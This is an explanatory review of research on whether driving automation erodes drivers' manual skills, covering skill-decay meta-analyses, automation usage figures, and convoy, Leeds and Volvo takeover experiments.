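# Does driving automation erode manual driving skill?

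## What it would mean for automation to erode driving skill

Driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of its driver for all or part of a journey. Most such systems still depend on a person who can take back control, so researchers have asked whether the people who use them can still drive well by hand. For example, a commuter might not have steered at motorway speed for eight months because the car handles that part of the journey. If thick fog then reduces the range of the car's sensors, the commuter may have to take the wheel while the traffic ahead is braking.

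If a driver takes over from automation in fog and drives badly for the next half-minute, lost skill is one possible reason. The driver may also have been reading or half asleep, or may never have driven much in fog.

### Levels of automation and the takeover

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (no driver needed anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in, often without any prompt, when the system makes a mistake. At Level 3, the car also watches the road under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must still "remain available to take control when requested" (People's Daily Online, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). The commuter in the fog has a Level 3 car, and the chime is a takeover request. In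 a Level 2 car, the commuter would have had to notice the fog unaided.

Researchers usually measure how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) defines takeover time as the interval from the request until the driver switches the automation off by steering, braking or pressing a button. It cites a review of 129 studies in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

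A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that takeover time predicts how well people drive afterwards. Pressing a button takes little skill, but the driver must also look up, find the wheel and pedals, work out where the other cars are and how fast they are approaching, choose what to do, and do it. Someone who has neither controlled the car nor followed what it was doing is "out of the loop" and has to work out the traffic situation from scratch. Even a driver whose skills are intact can fail to do all this in time.

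### Bainbridge's argument

The argument for expecting automation to erode skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the control rooms of process plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when conditions become abnormal. Taking over requires manual control, which depends on practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Without practice, the operator first loses the fine judgement of how much to act and when. A formerly experienced operator who has since only monitored "may now be an inexperienced one".

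This is worse because operators take over when something has gone wrong, and so need more skill than on an ordinary day. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran processes by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant, whereas a driver has seconds. She also pointed out that the people then monitoring automated plants had learned on manual ones and were relying on that skill, which their successors could not be expected to have. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

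The argument is persuasive, but it includes no measurements of operators before and after automation. It also rests on a premise that holds better in a control room than in a car. A plant operator may go months without controlling the process by hand, whereas most owners of an automated car still drive it out of their own street manually. How far the argument applies to driving depends on which parts of driving the car automates, how quickly skill at those parts fades, and how much manual driving remains.

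### What drivers could lose, and in what sense

Manual driving skill is the ability to control a car and respond to hazards without automation. It has four main parts. Lane keeping is making the small, continual steering corrections that hold a car in its lane. Speed and distance control is keeping a suitable speed and a safe gap from the vehicle in front. Hazard perception is noticing dangers early enough to act, such as a van about to pull out or a child standing between parked cars. Emergency handling covers hard braking, swerving and recovering from a skid.

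Level 2 automation takes over lane keeping and speed control but, in principle, leaves hazard perception to the driver. Level 3 also takes over watching the road. Most people rarely practise emergency handling even in a fully manual car, so automation removes little practice of that skill.

A decline in any of these parts can mean four different things. One is an after-effect, a disturbance that fades within minutes and would look the same in someone who had used automation once or a thousand times. For example, a driver might leave the motorway after forty minutes of automation, weave a little for the first minute on the slip road, and then drive as usual.

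Suppose instead that a driver gets used to glancing at a phone while the car holds its lane, and keeps doing it in an old car with no automation. The driver's ability to steer is unchanged. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, a change in habits or risk-taking that follows a system's introduction and that its designers did not intend.

Skill decay is a lasting loss of skill through lack of practice, and the loss remains after rest and a short warm-up. For example, after two years of near-constant automation, a driver might sleep well, drive by hand for half an hour to warm up, try hard, and still steer less smoothly or brake later than before those two years.

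Finally, somebody may pass the driving test and go straight into a car that keeps its own lane and distance. Five years later, that person may also handle fog badly, but because they never learned how, not because they lost the skill. This is Bainbridge's point about later generations, who need teaching rather than the practice that remedies skill decay.

Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish some of these. A briefing paper by PACTS (2023), Britain's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, separates an "acute" effect, the risk when a driver resumes control within a single journey, from a "chronic" one that builds up over repeated use. This distinction is useful, but the chronic effect is a gradual change in both "skills and expectations", and one can change without the other. A driver who watches less closely because they expect the car to brake can correct that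 when told to. Asking people to drive as carefully as they can is therefore a rough test of which has changed, because the instruction should largely override a habit but should not restore a lost skill.

### Which skills fade fastest

Psychologists have studied how unused skills fade since the early twentieth century, mostly by training people on a task and testing them again after days or months without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. It reports the loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the drop in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The loss was about zero straight after training and about 1.4 after more than a year without practice. A loss of 1.4 would put the average person below roughly 92% of the same group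 at the end of training.

The loss did not grow steadily between those two points. It was about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days but only 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. Only three results covered more than a year. These results do not provide a usable forgetting curve for drivers.

Skill on physical tasks, which rely on strength and coordination, fell by 0.75 on average, compared with 1.15 for cognitive tasks, which rely on perceiving, solving problems and deciding. This suggests that steering should last longer than hazard perception. In studies, airline pilots also kept their hand skills better than their thinking skills. Measures of speed declined less than measures of accuracy (0.32 compared with 1.00).

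One finding by Arthur and colleagues doesn't fit this picture well. Skill declined more on continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, than on fixed sequences of steps, such as a preflight check (1.04 against 0.71). Steering is a continuous task, and they had predicted from earlier experiments that such tasks would decline less. Their continuous category also included problem solving, though, which may explain the result.

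The individual experiments mostly support the earlier view. *The Doing*, Valerie Gawron's 2019 review of skill-retention research, describes a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge in which people practised controlling a spacecraft from launch to orbit. Their continuous control slipped only moderately over the first three months without practice, but their memory for step-by-step procedures was much worse after one month. Performance improved with one warm-up run and was back to standard after five. In a 1962 experiment by Fleishman and Parker, people kept a complex tracking skill almost intact for over a year, and it declined only after the fourteenth month.

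The largest synthesis so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills with a motor component. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mix of the two. The meta-analysis also says researchers need to separate retention from relearning. Someone who makes ten attempts at a test relearns along the way, so the average makes the first attempt look better than it was. For the commuter in the fog, the first attempt is the one that matters. Poor driving that improves after a minute of warming up falls outside the definition of skill decay, but it could still cause a crash.

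Driving skill would probably fade more slowly than these figures imply. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed, and people in a laboratory typically learn a new task over hours or days, whereas most drivers have years of practice. Earlier reviewers had named overlearning, meaning practice continued well past the point of first getting it right, as probably the strongest protection against loss. Arthur and colleagues could barely test this, because 83% of their results came with no information about it. For workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports a smaller average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap.

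Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the 2025 synthesis, cites evidence that motorcyclists who return after a break ride worse than those who never stopped. Tatel adds, however, that most drivers and riders probably do not go very long without using their skills. Automation usually reduces driving practice without ending it, but most retention studies tested people who had stopped practicing altogether.

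### How much driving the machine now does

Level 2 systems are now "ubiquitous on new vehicles", according to *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), a study for the US National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' preferences shifted toward Level 2 over that period.

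The best figures on how much drivers use automation, rather than just have it in their cars, come from the manufacturers. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reported in October 2026 that, by the company's figures, the system covered 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reported that the running total had passed 18 billion miles by late November, about 7.17 billion of them in cities, so drivers don't use the system only on motorways. Tesla says its manually driven fleet covers over 30 billion miles a year in the United States. These figures suggest that the software does about a quarter of the driving in these cars.

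For regular users the share must be higher. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, notes that the 1.74 million "subscriptions" include people who bought the software outright. Dividing the miles by that number gives about 5,400 miles a year per subscription. This estimate is crude because the miles are North American and the subscription count is company-wide, but it suggests that these users have handed over a large part of their driving.

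About 750,000 cars used Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free motorway system, for 7.1 million hours in a year, as Asia Today's *GM ‘슈퍼크루즈’, 핸즈프리 10억 마일 달성* reported in May 2026. That averages between nine and ten hours per car. More than half of owners use it every week, for an average of 24 minutes at a time, according to Auto.cz's *Vozy General Motors najely více než miliardu mil bez držení volantu*. A driver who gives up ten hours of motorway steering a year loses little practice. Studies of skill decay should start with the heaviest users, because an average over all owners would hide any decay among them.

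Level 3, by contrast, has almost vanished from private cars in the West. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz withdrew the only eyes-off system offered for private cars in the United States (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW then dropped its own from the 7 Series (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). Buyers were unimpressed, according to S&P Global (2026), because these systems, for most of their life, worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and regularly switched themselves off.

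China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models, one limited to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing and the other to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* (2026). In December 2026 the carmaker BYD obtained a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Tesla promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

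So the commuter in the fog is rare for now. Almost everyone who uses driving automation in a private car is supposed to watch the road, though they may not always do so. They mainly lose practice in steering and speed control, the skills that retention research suggests fade more slowly.

### How to measure a change, and how to pin it on skill

Driving experiments often measure the standard deviation of lateral position, or SDLP, which describes how much a car weaves within its lane. Suppose an instrument records the car's distance from its intended line five times, in metres, with negative numbers to the left: −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The average is zero. The squares of the five offsets add up to 0.18; dividing by five gives 0.036, and the square root of that is about 0.19 metres. A real study takes many readings a second, but the arithmetic is the same. Shifting all five readings half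 a metre to the right would leave the SDLP unchanged, so it doesn't show whether a car is steadily in the wrong place.

Time headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by one's own speed. At 100 km/h, a gap of 75 metres is a headway of 2.7 seconds. Drivers largely choose their headway, and one who follows at one second may be perfectly able to hold 2.7. A shorter headway after automation is therefore at least as likely to show a change of habit as a loss of ability. An increase in the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is harder to explain as a preference, though tiredness or phone use can also cause it.

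Neither number can identify skill decay without the right design around it. A convincing study would need:

- a manual baseline, which records how each person drove before using the automation, since drivers differ a great deal to begin with;
- a comparison group that drives by hand over the same period, preferably with people assigned to the groups at random, because drivers also change with the season, with age and with getting used to the test;
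- weeks or months of real use, long enough for a skill to fade, when even the quicker losses of motor skill in the 2025 synthesis took around half a year to reach the halfway mark;
- a rest between the last automated drive and the test, followed by a short warm-up, so that after-effects and simple rustiness have time to clear;
- a test with the automation switched off, in which the driver has to do the steering, the watching and the reacting.

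The test should also measure more than lane keeping. Lane keeping is probably the most durable driving skill, so a study that measures only SDLP could miss a decline in hazard perception.

Such a study is expensive, and it is hard to run with volunteers who have paid for a car that drives itself and would have to go months without using the automation. In 2023, PACTS called for long-term studies of drivers. Most experiments have been much shorter, and many measure how people drive in the first minutes after control returns to them from the automation.

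## The German convoy study: following distance and lane keeping just after automation

In a platoon, electronically linked vehicles brake and accelerate together, so they can follow one another only a few metres apart, which saves fuel. From 2005 to 2009, researchers at RWTH Aachen University worked on lorry platoons in a government-funded project called KONVOI. Drivers would join a convoy for part of a trip and drive the rest by hand. One question was how closely they would choose to follow after a long spell just behind another vehicle.

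In *Carryover Effects of Highly Automated Convoy Driving on Subsequent Manual Driving Performance*, Skottke, Debus and colleagues (2014) used a driving simulator to test whether automation affects manual driving just afterward. They measured time headway (the gap to the car ahead, in seconds) and SDLP (how much a car weaves within its lane) before and after a stretch of automated driving, and compared these drivers with people who never used the automation.

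### Twenty minutes in a convoy

Nineteen students and university employees drove a simulated road behind a Volkswagen Golf that kept to 100 km/h. The experimenters told them that only the Golf's driver knew the way, which discouraged overtaking. For the first 12 km, or about seven minutes, the participants steered and chose their own following distance. The automation then took over steering and speed for 33 km, or about 20 minutes, and held the car 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres) behind the Golf. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the automation was ending, and the participants drove another 12 km by hand.

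At the handover, the Golf accelerated away. Drivers then closed up to the distance they wanted and told the experimenter when they had reached it, which they all did within 2 km. Without this step, a short gap after the automation might have been the convoy gap that the driver had not yet widened. The researchers left these 2 km out of the analysis, so their figures start more than a minute after the automation ended and do not cover the takeover.

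By the last stretch, the drivers had also spent half an hour on a dull road, so comparing it with the first stretch is not enough to show what the automation did. Twenty-two other people drove 60 km by hand behind the same kind of lead car, and the researchers compared matching sections of road. The effect of automation is the change in the automated group minus the change in the manual group. For example, if weaving rose by 4 cm in both groups, automation would explain none of the increase.

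### Drivers followed more closely, then dropped back

After the automated stretch, drivers' average headway fell from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds, or from about 75 to 58 metres at 100 km/h. Their average minimum headway fell from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds. A few drivers followed at half a second, or about 14 metres.

If the car ahead brakes hard and both cars can brake equally well, the following driver must start braking within the headway time to avoid a collision. The average driver therefore had 0.6 seconds less margin. A headway of 2.1 seconds is still within the usual range of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds given by Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* Half a second leaves almost no time to react, so the few drivers who followed that closely are more worrying than the average.

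Headway in the manual group grew over the 60 km, as earlier research on long drives had found, so time at the wheel cannot explain the closer following in the automated group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. A comparison of 41 people would normally have 39 degrees of freedom, a figure that depends on the number of participants, but Skottke and colleagues report 21, which is what the 22 manual drivers alone would give. The test values would be significant with either number.

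The researchers also divided the 10 km before and the 10 km after the automation into 2 km sections. Headway shrank steadily from one section to the next before the automation and grew steadily afterwards. After about 10 km, or six minutes at 100 km/h, it had returned to roughly its level just before the automation began. If drivers had a general tendency to creep closer over time, headway would have kept shrinking after the automation ended.

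Drivers were already following more closely than at the start of the drive when the automation began, so "recovery" here means a return to that shorter headway. Their headway was still growing when the drive ended and might have grown further over a longer final stretch, as it did among the manual drivers.

### Weaving rose in both groups

SDLP in the automated group rose from 0.18 to 0.22 metres. Relative to the differences between drivers, this increase was about as large as the drop in headway (*d* = 0.9 compared with 0.87). Without the manual group, the researchers might have concluded that automation harmed both following distance and lane keeping.

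But the manual drivers also weaved more as time went on. The two groups' increases differed by less than chance would typically produce, so the most likely cause is time spent driving in the simulator. The automated group rated themselves more tired halfway through (9.3 against the manual group's 6.9 on a 15-point scale), but their weaving did not increase detectably more. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small additional effect of automation.

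Wille and colleagues reported in 2008 that professional lorry drivers weaved more after driving in a simulated automated convoy. The manual group's results in the 2014 experiment make that finding less credible, because they show that weaving can increase without any automation. Eick and Debus reported in 2005 that people who had followed at 0.3 seconds in a convoy went on to choose gaps as short as half a second. Skottke and colleagues, who share an author with that study, say that time at the wheel might have explained its result. The 2014 experiment makes this headway finding more credible.

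Researchers in Iowa ran a series of simulator experiments between 1995 and 1998 on an "automated highway" with one lane for self-driving cars. Schwarz, McGehee and Brown report in *Transfer of Control and Information Needs in Automated Highway System Driving* that drivers' steering and speed control seemed to improve after automated travel. In one experiment, however, 12 people who used no automation also improved. Without this comparison group, researchers could have credited the automation with the improvement.

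Other experiments on lane keeping have had conflicting results. James Miles and Thomas Strybel of California State University, Long Beach, found that in some conditions people strayed less within the lane after taking over from automation than when they had driven manually throughout, according to METRANS's *CSULB's Researchers James Miles and Thomas Strybel Evaluate the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, compared 30 simulator drivers who were given a lane-keeping aid with 18 manual drivers and reports adverse effects once the aid was gone, which were greatest among drivers who trusted it most. Miller's participants also did distracting tasks on a screen, and someone who has learned to look away while the car steers will probably drift when it stops steering, even if their steering skill is intact.

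### Does speed carry over as well?

The American programme also produced the best-known claim that speed carries over from automated to manual driving. Sixty people in the Iowa simulator travelled in an automated lane at about 105, 129 or 153 km/h, then had to move into an ordinary lane with a limit of 88.5 km/h. Those travelling at 153 km/h left the automated lane at about 113 km/h, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995) calls a "carry-over effect". Levitan and Bloomfield, who worked on the same programme, also reported in 1998 that drivers went well over the limit after leaving a fast automated lane.

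This evidence is weaker than the German headway result. The simulated road had no lane for slowing down, so a driver leaving the automated lane at 153 km/h had to lose about 65 km/h while looking for a gap in slower traffic. Some of the excess speed was probably left over from the automated lane rather than chosen by the driver. The German study avoided the equivalent problem because the Golf's acceleration made drivers choose a new following distance themselves.

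### A shifted sense of distance, or a changed view of risk

Skottke and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter headways. One is sensory adaptation, in which the senses adjust to prolonged exposure. After 20 minutes at 8 metres, a gap of 40 metres may look generous, just as 50 km/h feels strangely slow to a driver who has just left a motorway. The other is learning. The drivers spent 20 minutes very close to another car and nothing bad happened, so they may have concluded, perhaps without noticing, that close following is safer than they had thought.

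The gradual recovery fits sensory adaptation well. Once the Golf had moved away, the drivers saw ordinary gaps again, and their sense of distance could have readjusted over the next few minutes. A new belief about risk should last longer, since nothing in the final 12 km contradicted it. But a driver could also become more cautious gradually after taking back responsibility for braking, which would produce much the same curve. The researchers do not choose between the two accounts.

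Their questionnaire does not settle the matter either. More than 80% of the automated group called the convoy gap "very close", and more than half found the system "highly uncomfortable", so the gap had apparently not come to look normal. But about two-thirds rated the system as safe or more safe than unsafe, as the learning account would predict. The participants answered after the final manual stretch, when any shift in their sense of distance would have largely worn off. Asking them to judge distances by eye immediately before and after the automation would have been a more direct test.

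### The Leeds study of ordinary following

A gap of 0.3 seconds is much shorter than people normally keep, so the German result might apply only to convoys. Louw and colleagues tested more ordinary gaps in the University of Leeds simulator, as part of L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 driving. They analysed data from 28 of 32 drivers, excluding three who had not followed the lead car as instructed and one with missing data. On a simulated urban road with a limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), participants first followed a car by hand for about five minutes. They then alternated between automated and manual stretches of about five minutes each. During automation, the car followed at 1.5 seconds in some stretches and 0.5 seconds in others.

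In the Leeds study, average headway was 3.78 seconds in the first manual stretch and 2.7 seconds after automation, a larger drop than in the German study. But the Leeds study had no group that drove manually throughout, and the manual baseline always came first. The researchers note that 3.78 seconds is longer than drivers usually keep on real roads, possibly because the participants were still getting used to the simulator. Some of the drop may therefore not be due to automation.

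The comparison between the two automated headways is more reliable, because every driver experienced both and the researchers varied the order. Drivers shortened their headway by 1.25 seconds after the 0.5-second condition and by 0.9 seconds after the 1.5-second condition. The 0.35-second difference, about 6 metres at 40 mph, is a carry-over from the gap the automated car had kept. Headway also fell more when the lead car was still there as drivers took over (1.23 seconds) than when it had turned off and another car appeared later (0.92 seconds). Even after following at 0.5 seconds, drivers averaged about 2.5 seconds, so they did not simply copy the automation.

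The Leeds experiment also bears on the two explanations. Half of the participants had to watch the road during automation, as at Level 2. The others, as at Level 3, searched for an upward-pointing arrow in a grid on a touchscreen. If a shifted sense of distance caused the effect, this second group should have shown less of it, but both groups shortened their headway by practically the same amount. This is only weak evidence against the sensory explanation, because the people using the touchscreen may have glanced up or seen the lead car in their peripheral vision. Everyone also had 10 to 13 seconds between the takeover request and taking control, with the lead car in view in half of the trials.

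Louw and colleagues favour the risk account. According to a theory called risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel at a level they accept, and a stretch of close following without incident makes that risk feel smaller. The drivers' answers fit this poorly. For the 0.5-second condition, 84% disagreed that the automated car had kept a safe distance, while 76% thought the 1.5-second distance safe. Yet they followed more closely after the 0.5-second condition. If they had learned that close following was harmless, they could not report it. They also judged the change in their own driving inaccurately. In the 1.5-second condition, drivers who said that automation had altered their driving tended to have changed less.

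Studies of adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, have also had mixed results. Louw and colleagues cite one study in which drivers kept shorter headways, one in which experienced users kept longer ones, and one that found no change. This may be because the systems kept different gaps and drivers moved towards whatever gap they were used to.

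### How far to trust the German result

The German study is informative because it has a manual group, but that group is also its weakest part. The researchers added it later and tested it in Aachen, whereas the automated group had driven in Würzburg. They did not assign drivers to the groups at random, and the manual drivers were younger. Their average age was 24 and the oldest was 29, compared with an average of 29 and a maximum of 43 in the automated group. Comparing each driver with their own manual baseline does not correct for these differences if younger people respond differently to a long, boring drive, or if something about the Aachen site changed how drivers responded.

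The two groups also differed in following distance. The automated group was driven 0.3 seconds behind a car, while the other group chose its own distances. A third group, driven automatically at a normal distance, would have shown whether automation or close following caused the change. The Leeds comparison suggests that the length of the gap matters, but without a manual group it cannot show what automation does at an ordinary gap. The German road also had little traffic, no junctions and a lead car at constant speed. Skottke and colleagues think the light traffic may have encouraged short headways.

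Despite these weaknesses, the change in following distance is best described as an after-effect. It appeared after 20 minutes of automation and faded within about 10 km, without training. Twenty minutes is too short to erode a skill that people have practised for years. The Leeds drivers' headway was also no more variable after automation than before, which suggests that they could still hold a chosen gap equally well. Weaving increased among the manual drivers too, so it looks more like ordinary deterioration over a long drive and probably belongs under none of the four headings.

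Skottke and colleagues call the headway change behavioural adaptation, using the term more broadly. The shorter gap would count as a changed habit only if it persisted on later journeys, and neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session. A commuter who leaves a convoy twice a day might return to their usual distance each time, or might gradually adopt a shorter one permanently. The German researchers recommend warning drivers about the effect beforehand and alerting them to short gaps as the convoy breaks up. The Leeds team recommends that automated cars keep longer headways.

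## The Volvo test-track study: does a longer automated stretch make the takeover worse?

The German convoy experiment did not include the takeover and used only one length of automation, so it could not show whether an hour of automation does more harm than five minutes. Several research teams have varied the length, which should matter if the effect on drivers builds up over time.

Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (*Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, 2019) put 30 people in a simulator for three automated stretches, lasting ten minutes, one hour and ten minutes. Participants watched a film of their choice during each stretch until they were asked to take over. After the hour-long stretch they were drowsier, took about half a second longer to react and made sharper avoiding manoeuvres. Everyone had already practised one takeover by then, which should have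 made the second easier.

Jarosch and Bengler (2018), in *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task*, compared two studies in a BMW simulator that differed only in how long the automation ran, 25 minutes or 50. Trained raters scored the takeovers from video. More drivers collided or lost control after the longer ride, and its length seemed to matter more than what people did during it. In another simulator experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues compared 5 minutes with 20 and found that takeover times differed by only 0.1 seconds and the manoeuvres were no rougher. These results would be consistent if takeovers start to get worse somewhere after 20 minutes.

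Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024), in *Getting back in the loop*, tested whether takeover performance worsens steadily with time. They gave 51 students 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of Level 3 driving in a simulator while a superhero film played. The car ahead then braked from 113 to 33 km/h, and the driver had 8.3 seconds to avoid it without automatic emergency braking. Average takeover time rose with each step, from 3.2 seconds after 5 minutes to 4.5 seconds after an hour, but with 12 or 13 people in each group, the differences could have been chance. The researchers then merged the groups into under and over 30 minutes and found a significant difference, 3.35 against 4.33 seconds. They chose this split after seeing the trend, which weakens the result. The averages also omit the drivers who crashed, some of whom never responded to the takeover request.

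Crashes did not rise steadily with the length of the automated stretch. Two of the 13 drivers in the 5-minute group crashed, none in the 15-minute group, three of 13 in the 45-minute group and one of 12 in the 60-minute group. Everyone repeated the drive after a break, and the pattern was much the same. Judging from the video, only two of the drivers who crashed were extremely drowsy, and the others were engrossed in the film. The 15-minute group was watching a fight when the takeover request came, which may have kept them alert, although a fight scene did not help the 45-minute group on its second drive.

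### A real car and a row of cones

Pipkorn and colleagues studied the question on a test track near Gothenburg instead of in a simulator. Seventeen Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, each drove a Volvo XC90. Whenever the "automation" was on, a second driver in the back seat drove the car with another steering wheel. The participants had heard that the car needed a safety driver there. This method, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, lets researchers study Level 3 driving without a finished Level 3 system.

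Participants followed a robot-controlled car. When that car changed lanes, it revealed twelve cones representing roadworks, and they had to steer a set path between them. Each participant encountered the cones four times: once for practice, once as a manual baseline, and once each after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation. During automation they played a game on a tablet. Nine people had the short automated stretch first and eight had the long one first.

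The takeover request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible and 9 to 11 seconds before the car would reach the first of them. To switch off the automation, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The averages were:

| | Manual baseline | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (seconds) | none | 2.91 | 3.53 |
| Start of steering (seconds before the first cone) | 3.01 | 3.37 | 3.19 |
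| Top speed (km/h) | 64.7 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.57 |
| Peak forward acceleration (m/s²) | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.17 |

Nobody crashed. Takeovers were about half a second slower after the longer stretch, but four drivers account for most of that difference. They let go of the buttons too soon and had to press again, which nobody did after the short stretch. Without those four, the average takeover time after the 14-minute stretch was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to the buttons rather than to tiredness. Drivers who are used to clicking a cruise-control button may have clicked these by reflex, especially when absorbed in a game.

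After automation, drivers began steering slightly earlier and drove about 3 km/h faster than in the manual baseline. They seem to have slowed a little while finding the accelerator, then sped up to catch the car in front. The higher speed alone could explain their slightly stronger sideways acceleration, which was still mild. It stayed below 2.5 m/s², while an evasive swerve starts at about 4 m/s². Accelerations after automation were 1.2 to 1.3 times the manual level on the track, compared with about 1.7 times in one earlier simulator study and two to three times in another.

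The differences in steering, speed and acceleration after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people can take over after 14 minutes of automation and drive through roadworks almost as they would have without it.

### Reasons for caution

The early warning probably helped a lot. In many simulator experiments, the request to take over and the hazard appear at the same moment, so part of the harm attributed to automation is the time people need to get into position, whereas manual drivers are already in position. On the test track, all but three takeovers were complete before the cones came into view, and all three exceptions followed the longer stretch. That makes the experiment a better test of how people steer once they are ready, but a poor guide to sudden emergencies, such as those in fog, when a driver may not get nine seconds' warning.

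The task was also gentler than those in the simulator studies, which typically used speeds above 100 km/h and a broken-down car in the lane. Drivers passed the cones at 60 to 70 km/h, which required careful steering but no hard braking or swerving. The task did not test hazard recognition, which researchers at Macquarie University found to be slower during automated driving.

The order of the runs is a more serious weakness. The manual baseline always came second, after a single practice run, and the automated runs came third and fourth. By then the drivers knew where the cones were and how to get round them, so practice could have hidden a small decline in steering caused by automation. Practice might even explain why they steered earlier after automation. Another manual run at the end would have helped to separate the two effects. The comparison between 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation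 is more reliable, because the researchers varied the order of those runs, but it covers a narrow range. The simulator experiments that found clear harm used 50 minutes or more.

In a follow-up on the same track, *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) dealt with the practice problem by having each driver meet the hazard, a stationary inflatable car, only once. They randomly assigned 48 Volvo employees to three groups. One group steered by hand for 30 minutes while adaptive cruise control kept the speed. The other two had 30 minutes of simulated automation and then received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before reaching the hazard. The car in front hid the inflatable car until about three seconds before impact, although drivers could have glimpsed it earlier from a bend.

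Again, nobody crashed. Drivers with the 9-second warning steered more sharply and slightly later than the cruise-control group, with a peak sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s² against 2.1. With an 18-second warning, the peak was only 1.5 because drivers had slowed down in preparation. Doubling the warning time made more difference than half an hour of automation did. The cruise-control drivers had also handed over part of the task, though, so they were not a fully manual baseline.

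An earlier experiment with the same hazard shows that people can crash even when their driving skills are intact. Participants supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes and got no warning before the obstacle appeared. About a third hit it. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it, so they did not realise they had to act, or realised too late.

### Tiredness, sleepiness and lost calibration

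If an hour of automation does lead to worse takeovers than ten minutes, tiredness could explain this without any loss of skill. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues distinguished active fatigue, which comes from working hard at the wheel, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do. In a driving simulator, they used gusts of wind to produce active fatigue and full automation to produce passive fatigue. Passive fatigue should build up the longer the driver sits idle. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, found that drivers who could choose to use automation were slower to steer in an emergency, and they warned that the fatigue may persist after the driver has taken back control.

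Drowsiness is a related but separate cause. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* covers 29 studies, in which drowsiness tended to increase with both the duration and the level of automation. Time of day can matter more than automation. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, 89 people drove on a Swedish motorway, either by hand or with Level 2 automation. Driving at night while short of sleep made them much sleepier, whereas automation had a slight effect.

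The third possibility is a loss of calibration. A driver has learned how far the car turns for a given movement of the wheel at a given speed, and keeps that knowledge accurate by steering and watching the result. With hands off the wheel, the driver can't do this, so the knowledge may become less accurate the longer the automation runs, though a few bends should restore it. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether this contributed to their drivers' slightly different steering.

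Each of the three causes would make the takeover worse after a longer automated stretch. A break, a night's sleep or a short spell of steering would remove them, but would not reverse skill decay.

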